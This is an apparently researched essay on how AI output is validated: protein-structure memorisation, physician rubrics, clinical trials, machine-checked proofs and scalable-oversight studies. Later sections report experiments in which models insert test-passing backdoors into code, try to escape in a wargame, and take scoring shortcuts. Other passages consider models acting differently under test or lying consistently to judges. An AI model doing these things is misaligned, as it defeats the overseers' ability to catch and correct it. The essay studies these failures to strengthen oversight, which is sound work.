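Tu infers that Anthropic trained its latest models on many protein sequences, because the models did better on protein families with more known members. One would expect this if they had learned from sequence databases rather than from papers about proteins.

A further check suggests that Claude had not simply memorised the test proteins. Tu and the computational biologist Leo Chen collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than half of their sequence with any earlier protein. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so they had evidently learned patterns that apply to new proteins. AlphaFold works similarly, and it too sometimes relies on memorised structures, most visibly for proteins that can switch between two folds.

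So "recall" can mean having learned how families of proteins vary, which is useful for a new protein, or having stored particular answers, which is not. A high score on published structures could come from either. Tu's result doesn't show that Claude can fold proteins, since predicting the next amino acid is a different task. However, Губайловский's *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* reports that researchers who followed up the test found that Claude could handle one of the key stages of structure prediction. GPT-6.2 showed almost no knowledge of sequences in Tu's test, so memorised sequences probably don't explain OpenAI's binders.

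The same difficulty affects other parts of chemistry. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) audits 22 models on 12 benchmarks of molecular properties by looking for answers that match published values digit for digit. A model that calculates a property should usually be slightly off, so a run of exact matches suggests that it is retrieving the values. This check is less reliable for protein structures, because a model may reproduce a remembered structure with slight distortions. The cleanest solution is still the one CASP uses, which is to test the model before the laboratory publishes the structure. Even then, familiar and unfamiliar targets need separate scores, as Miao proposes for RNA.

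### Physicians' marking schemes

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses a panel of doctors because medical advice has no experimental structure to compare it with. The 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote marking schemes for 5,000 conversations about health, most of them between a model and a patient or clinician. Each scheme lists things a good answer should include or avoid, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

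Suppose the scoring scheme for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and deducts 6 for suggesting a painkiller and a night's rest. An answer that recommends an ambulance but also suggests a painkiller and rest earns 2 of the 12 available points, or 17%. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets. Arora and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

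Physicians also wrote their own answers. When they could start from the answers of September 2024 models, they improved on them, but they did not improve on the answers of April 2025 models. Doctors' criteria can therefore still rank models whose answers doctors cannot improve, an advantage of a marking scheme over a direct comparison with a doctor. Checking whether an answer mentions an ambulance is easier than writing the best possible answer, and doctors do not normally write chat messages for much of their day.

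A marking scheme still has the weakness of any panel, because a model gets no credit for a correct point that all the physicians missed. Long answers also have more chances to meet the positive criteria, even if a patient would not read to the end.

### What happens when people use the advice

HealthBench scores only the model's answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do when they use the models, in a randomised experiment reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever method they normally would.

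When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from the ones a model offered. Standard medical exam questions and tests with simulated patients had not predicted this failure. The three models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users. The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than seeking help for their own health, and a panel of doctors decided the right answers.

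*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of an AI assistant that advised clinicians treating real patients at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The assistant used GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, and some of the researchers worked for OpenAI. It checked the clinician's notes during a visit and interrupted only if it found a possible serious problem. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the assistant.

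Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. As in HealthBench, doctors rated the care more highly when a good model contributed to it. Unlike the British participants, the clinicians knew which details mattered and had already written them down, and Penda had coached them to act on the warnings.

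The patients' own reports were less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, so the result is compatible with a useful improvement in health or with none. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and reliably detecting a difference this small would take more than 20,000 patients in each group.

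The physicians' ratings may also overstate the benefit because they were based on written records, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. As with the extra cancers detected in MASAI, the evidence that the AI changed what clinicians did is stronger than the evidence that patients ended up healthier.

### Where experts still have the higher standard

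All these complications arise because the models are roughly as good as the people judging them, or better. In some open-ended work, experts are still clearly ahead, and ordinary marking by hand is enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), for example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had their output marked against what it would expect of an employee.

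None of the models reached that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first approach, and they had trouble identifying which of their findings mattered most.

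The 17-point gap is a good reason to keep marking by hand, because the benchmark scores had not shown it. But the standard is one small organisation's judgement about its own work. Another employer might value different things, although other researchers would also recognise the faults the markers describe.

Epoch also found that the models ranked their own output above better work by people, so marking by a model would probably have made the results too favourable. HealthBench reduces this risk by having its grading model check only whether an answer meets a specific criterion written by a physician. The risk is much greater when a model judges overall quality.

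### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, checking a result can be almost independent of the reader's ability. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians or AI models write each definition, statement and step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step is missing or wrong.

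The kernel is therefore a nearly perfect reference for whether a proof is valid. It does not matter whether the model was trained on flawed human proofs or remembered the argument, or whether any living mathematician can follow it. Google DeepMind used this approach at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where its AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems with proofs in Lean.

People had first translated those problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake at that stage can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose someone means to state a theorem about all even numbers greater than 4 but accidentally writes "greater than 4 and less than 3". No number satisfies both conditions, so the kernel will accept a proof of whatever the theorem claims about such numbers. A mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions to notice the mistake. That is usually far less work than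 reading the proof, and it takes no more skill when the proof is longer.

The check also doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving. A model could produce thousands of valid proofs of trivial facts, and mathematicians would still have to pick out the important results. Judging importance is close to the part of research where Epoch's markers found the models weakest.

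## Which validation methods carry over to overseeing general models

Many tasks for general-purpose models have no equivalent of a later diagnosis or a density map. This creates the problem that safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an AI system that may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision here means the labels, rewards and criticism that developers use to train a model, as well as a person's decision to accept or reject one of its answers.

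### Testing supervisors while experts are still ahead

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment, which is based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which is why the experiment is called sandwiching. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from experts. Once these participants are satisfied with the answers, the experts grade them. The participants are in much the same position as people supervising a model that surpasses every expert, except that the experts can still tell them where they went wrong.

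Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a chat model of the time. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories after only five minutes with each story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Who answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
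| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but people sometimes believed confident false claims that they had no way to check. When the four participants' combined confidence in an exam answer was at its maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a model that surpassed the experts. They excluded one participant from each group of five because that person knew or had read too much to count as a non-expert.

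Sandwiching requires graders who are better than the model. In breast screening and protein structure prediction, experts were no longer reliably better than the programs, so researchers graded the programs against later diagnoses and laboratory measurements. Researchers could do the same in a sandwiching experiment. For example, people with no medical training could supervise a mammography program, and researchers could grade their decisions against the cancers found over the next three years. For a general model, this works only on tasks where a later outcome or a measurement can show the correct answer.

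### What each method requires

| Method | What it requires | Task that meets the condition | Task that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Members who can recognise a right answer and do not all make the same mistakes | Checking medical advice for known warning signs | Judging research that no panel member can follow |
| Stronger test | A source of truth that is more accurate than the model and independent of it | Designing a protein that binds to a target | Deciding whether a tax is fair |
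| Later outcomes | A result that arrives in time, whatever people decided, and that the answer does not change | Forecasting next month's unemployment rate | Planning a country's energy supply for 30 years |
| Randomised comparison | Many similar cases, and tolerable harm if the model fails | Assisting clinicians with routine visits | Advising on a single peace treaty |
| Blind prediction | An answer that is not yet public and that the model cannot influence | Predicting the result of an unfinished experiment | Explaining the causes of a past war |
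| Shortcut test | A feature that should not matter and that researchers can change on its own | Reviewing code after someone renames the variables | Choosing a research direction when nobody knows what should matter |

Forecasting is among the easiest tasks to check, because the outcome cannot be in the model's training data. But one forecast proves little, and even 100 give only a rough check. If a model correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen, but any number from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. People may also act on a forecast and change the outcome, as doctors do when they treat a cancer that a pathologist has graded as dangerous.

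Computers can also check code by running tests, but a test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), models inserted backdoors into programs. A backdoor counted only if the program still passed its original tests and gave a wrong result on an input the attacker had chosen, so passing those tests could not distinguish a backdoored program from a safe one. A machine-checked proof is stronger because it covers every case within the theorem's statement, but somebody still has to state the right theorem.

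Long plans fail several conditions because their results arrive late, other events affect those results, and usually only one plan is carried out. Carrying out only one plan creates a severe form of verification bias, because a company that rejects a model's plan never learns whether it would have worked. For small, repeated decisions, the company could carry out a random sample of the suggestions it would normally reject, if a bad one would do little harm.

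Value judgements are hard to validate because no later event reveals the right answer. A panel can establish what its members agree on, as the retina specialists did with sharper definitions for their grading scale. That agreement is useful if a model is meant to follow a particular group's standards, but it cannot show that those standards are right.

### Supervisors who know less than the model

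People might be able to supervise a model that knows more than they do by questioning it or looking up its claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Confirmation bias* and found that neither worked better than simply accepting the model's answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, discussed the question with a language model and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was right on three of the four. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 mistakes. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers.

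Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but the study did not establish an overall benefit. A supervisor who mainly wants to catch errors might still prefer this method.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions, with its reasons, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Recording a guess before seeing each answer did not prevent this bias.

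Ten other people did the research without any AI and scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that capable researchers may do better if they reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes checks that pass false claims from checks that people carry out incorrectly. Both failures probably happened here. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions would help a non-expert, and people then interpreted what they found in favour of the answer they had seen. Repeating a check helps only if the failures are independent. If each round lets through 40% of false claims, five independent rounds let through about 1%, but five rounds by someone who already believes the claim may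 let through far more.

These results also cast doubt on the explanation for Bowman and colleagues' more encouraging ones. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly after exchanging more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they do. This evidence is indirect, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues also say the strategy does not explain the gains on the story questions.

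### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Another approach is to ask experts only questions they can still answer. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient, but may be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose a question has K options, each within one specialist's field. Researchers pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, they check whether the model avoided that option. A model that chose the right answer always avoids it. A model that chose a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong options. If the model avoids the rejected option in a share q of these cases,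 then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so researchers need more of them. Matching the precision of full answers takes 3.9 times as many labels for a model that is 70% accurate on questions with four options, and 71 times as many for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options. On a set of medical exam questions, Yin and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 90.6% from rejections alone, compared with 92.7% from the complete answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 options, the estimate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, which was too imprecise to be useful.

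These tests involved no specialists. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers, so all the rejections were correct. With four options, if specialists failed to recognise a condition in their own field 10% of the time, a perfect model would appear only about 90% accurate. The method reduces how much each expert needs to know, but experts must still be more reliable than the model within their own fields. It also needs a list of options that includes the correct one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can be put in this form, for example by asking each engineer whether a fault could come from their part of a product.

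### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related question: whether a model can learn to outperform a supervisor who makes many mistakes. They replaced the human supervisor with a weak model and trained a strong model on its labels. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

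where the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chat models.

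The student can outperform its teacher because it does not have to reproduce every mistake, just as a network can learn digits from mostly wrong labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right about some things the other gets wrong. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can therefore learn from a 70% accurate teacher and reach 75%. There is less to gain if the two models make the same mistakes.

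Later studies found that the method is fragile. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that the student often did worse than its weak teachers when the data changed. The researchers got better results by learning how much weight to give each of several teachers, much as Google's researchers had weighted the simulated eye doctors. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student, so they let it use its own answers to questions it could probably answer. This improved its scores but removed the outside check on those questions. In the theoretical model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), adding more labels improves the student under some conditions and harms it under others.

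In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about chat preferences. The Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

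The agents also found shortcuts. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher. In coding, the agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right, much as the pneumonia network had learned to recognise hospitals. The researchers discovered these shortcuts by inspecting the agents' methods, and disqualified the entries. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and received a score for each, which made shortcuts easier for them to find, whereas CASP's blind tests give entrants no such feedback.

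Progress was fast because the researchers had the correct labels and could score every idea automatically. Someone supervising a model on a question with no known answer cannot calculate the gap. The weak model may also be a poor substitute for a person. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a common human misconception may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's haphazard errors.

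### Measuring the supervision itself

Scoring a supervision method by how often the supervisor reaches the right answer can be misleading, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. A judge who believes everything a model says will score well if the model is usually truthful, even though nobody is supervising it. In Recchia and colleagues' studies, such a judge would have scored 75%, higher than the participants' average.

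They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth:

score = log(p_true) − log(p_false).

Here p_true is how strongly the judge believes the model when it argues for the right answer, and p_false is how strongly the judge believes it when it argues for a wrong one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who believes every argument gets a score of zero.

One experiment compared ways of helping a judge, played by a small language model, with 100 school mathematics questions. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, worked best. The judge did worse after questioning a single model than with no help, perhaps because the conversation gave the model more chances to mislead the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a related experiment with people in both roles, in which many of the judges' mistakes arose because the person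 they were questioning had obscured the relevant evidence.

There is still little evidence that debate works as an oversight method. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes debate as mainly theoretical. The review reports better evidence for supervising a model's individual steps in mathematics, where each step has an answer that can be checked, but notes that open-ended work by AI agents often has no such answers.

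Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of 11. In each of four games, a weaker model, the guard, tried to catch or stop a stronger one. The researchers then calculated the chance of success for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. The table gives the results when the last model is 400 points above the first in general ability.

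| Game | The guard's task | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The games are too artificial to estimate real failure rates, because the models were playing roles and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The differences between games are more informative. Stronger debaters did not persuade the judge of false answers more often, and stronger judges did better, so debate may hold up relatively well as models improve. Stronger saboteurs won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked rather than because they hid them better.

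### Checking what people still understand

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar method in production. They argue that the volume of AI output will likely overwhelm human supervisors well before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

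A study of public code from 224 organisations examined whether people still review code closely. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, although cleaner code or more automated checking could also explain the drop.

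Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for a piece of work instead of its code. An independent auditor would choose the work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team at short notice. Without using AI to answer, the team would have to explain the work's design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field fully can. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gaps in its understanding.

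The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, it takes 90.

No company has yet tried such audits. Passing one would not show that the work is correct, because people can understand a method and share its mistakes. Understanding is also not always necessary, since a laboratory can confirm that a protein binds even if nobody can explain how a model designed it. It matters most where people's judgement is the only check. There, an audit could reveal that a review panel no longer understands what it is approving, which counting approvals would not show.

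### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A mammography program gives the same narrow kind of output for every image and has no information about whether it is being tested. The same version should therefore give the same result for the same image in an NHS study and in an NHS clinic. A general model reads instructions, files and other clues about its situation, and may behave differently if these suggest a test. Developers could then measure good behaviour during testing that does not continue in use.

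Most of the experiments above do not address this possibility, because researchers told the model to argue for a false answer or to sabotage a program. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark works only because current models follow such instructions. A model that misled people on its own initiative might be more careful about when it did so. Recchia and colleagues also found that many participants who caught the model's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model that lied consistently.

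Testing on real work, as in the live NHS test and the Kenyan clinics, removes some of the clues that it is a test. A company could likewise wait until a model has finished its work and then choose a random sample to inspect closely, so that nothing in the task would distinguish the inspected work from the rest. But it could not safely use real work to find out, for example, whether a model would misuse access to a power grid.

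Average accuracy also reveals little about rare, severe failures. A model that fails catastrophically on one task in 10,000 can still be 99.99% accurate. By the formula for audits, reviewers would need to check about 46,000 randomly chosen tasks to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires the rate of core damage in nuclear reactors to stay below one in 10,000 per year. A missed cancer can be fatal, but each reading affects one woman, who may have another mammogram a few years later. An AI agent with access to many computer systems could do widespread damage before anyone reviewed its work. For such risks, limiting what an agent can do may matter more than better estimating how often it is right.

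Outcomes may also come too late, because a screening trial like EDITH takes years and companies replace general models within months. Late outcomes can still show which quick checks to trust. If plans that a panel rated highly in 2026 turn out no better than the others by 2030, the panel's ratings of later models deserve less weight. But even a panel with a good record could misjudge newer models if those models make different kinds of mistakes.

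The medical and protein cases still show the value of setting up independent checks before they are needed. CASP had been running blind tests for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 began to rival experiments. The NHS could test AI on old mammograms because it had kept the images, each reader's decision and many of the later diagnoses. Users of general models could start similar records now by saving both the answers they accept and those they reject, following up a random sample of each, and keeping some experimental results unpublished for future tests.

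Bowman and colleagues also argue for beginning early, because experts who are still better than a model can catch a supervision method's mistakes before they do harm. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff could still see clear faults in the best models' research, so there is still time for this in some kinds of work. A fair objection is that CASP and the NHS both began with a question that had a definite answer, whether or not anyone knew it yet. When people choose between competing values, they can record what they decided and why, but no later measurement will show who was right.
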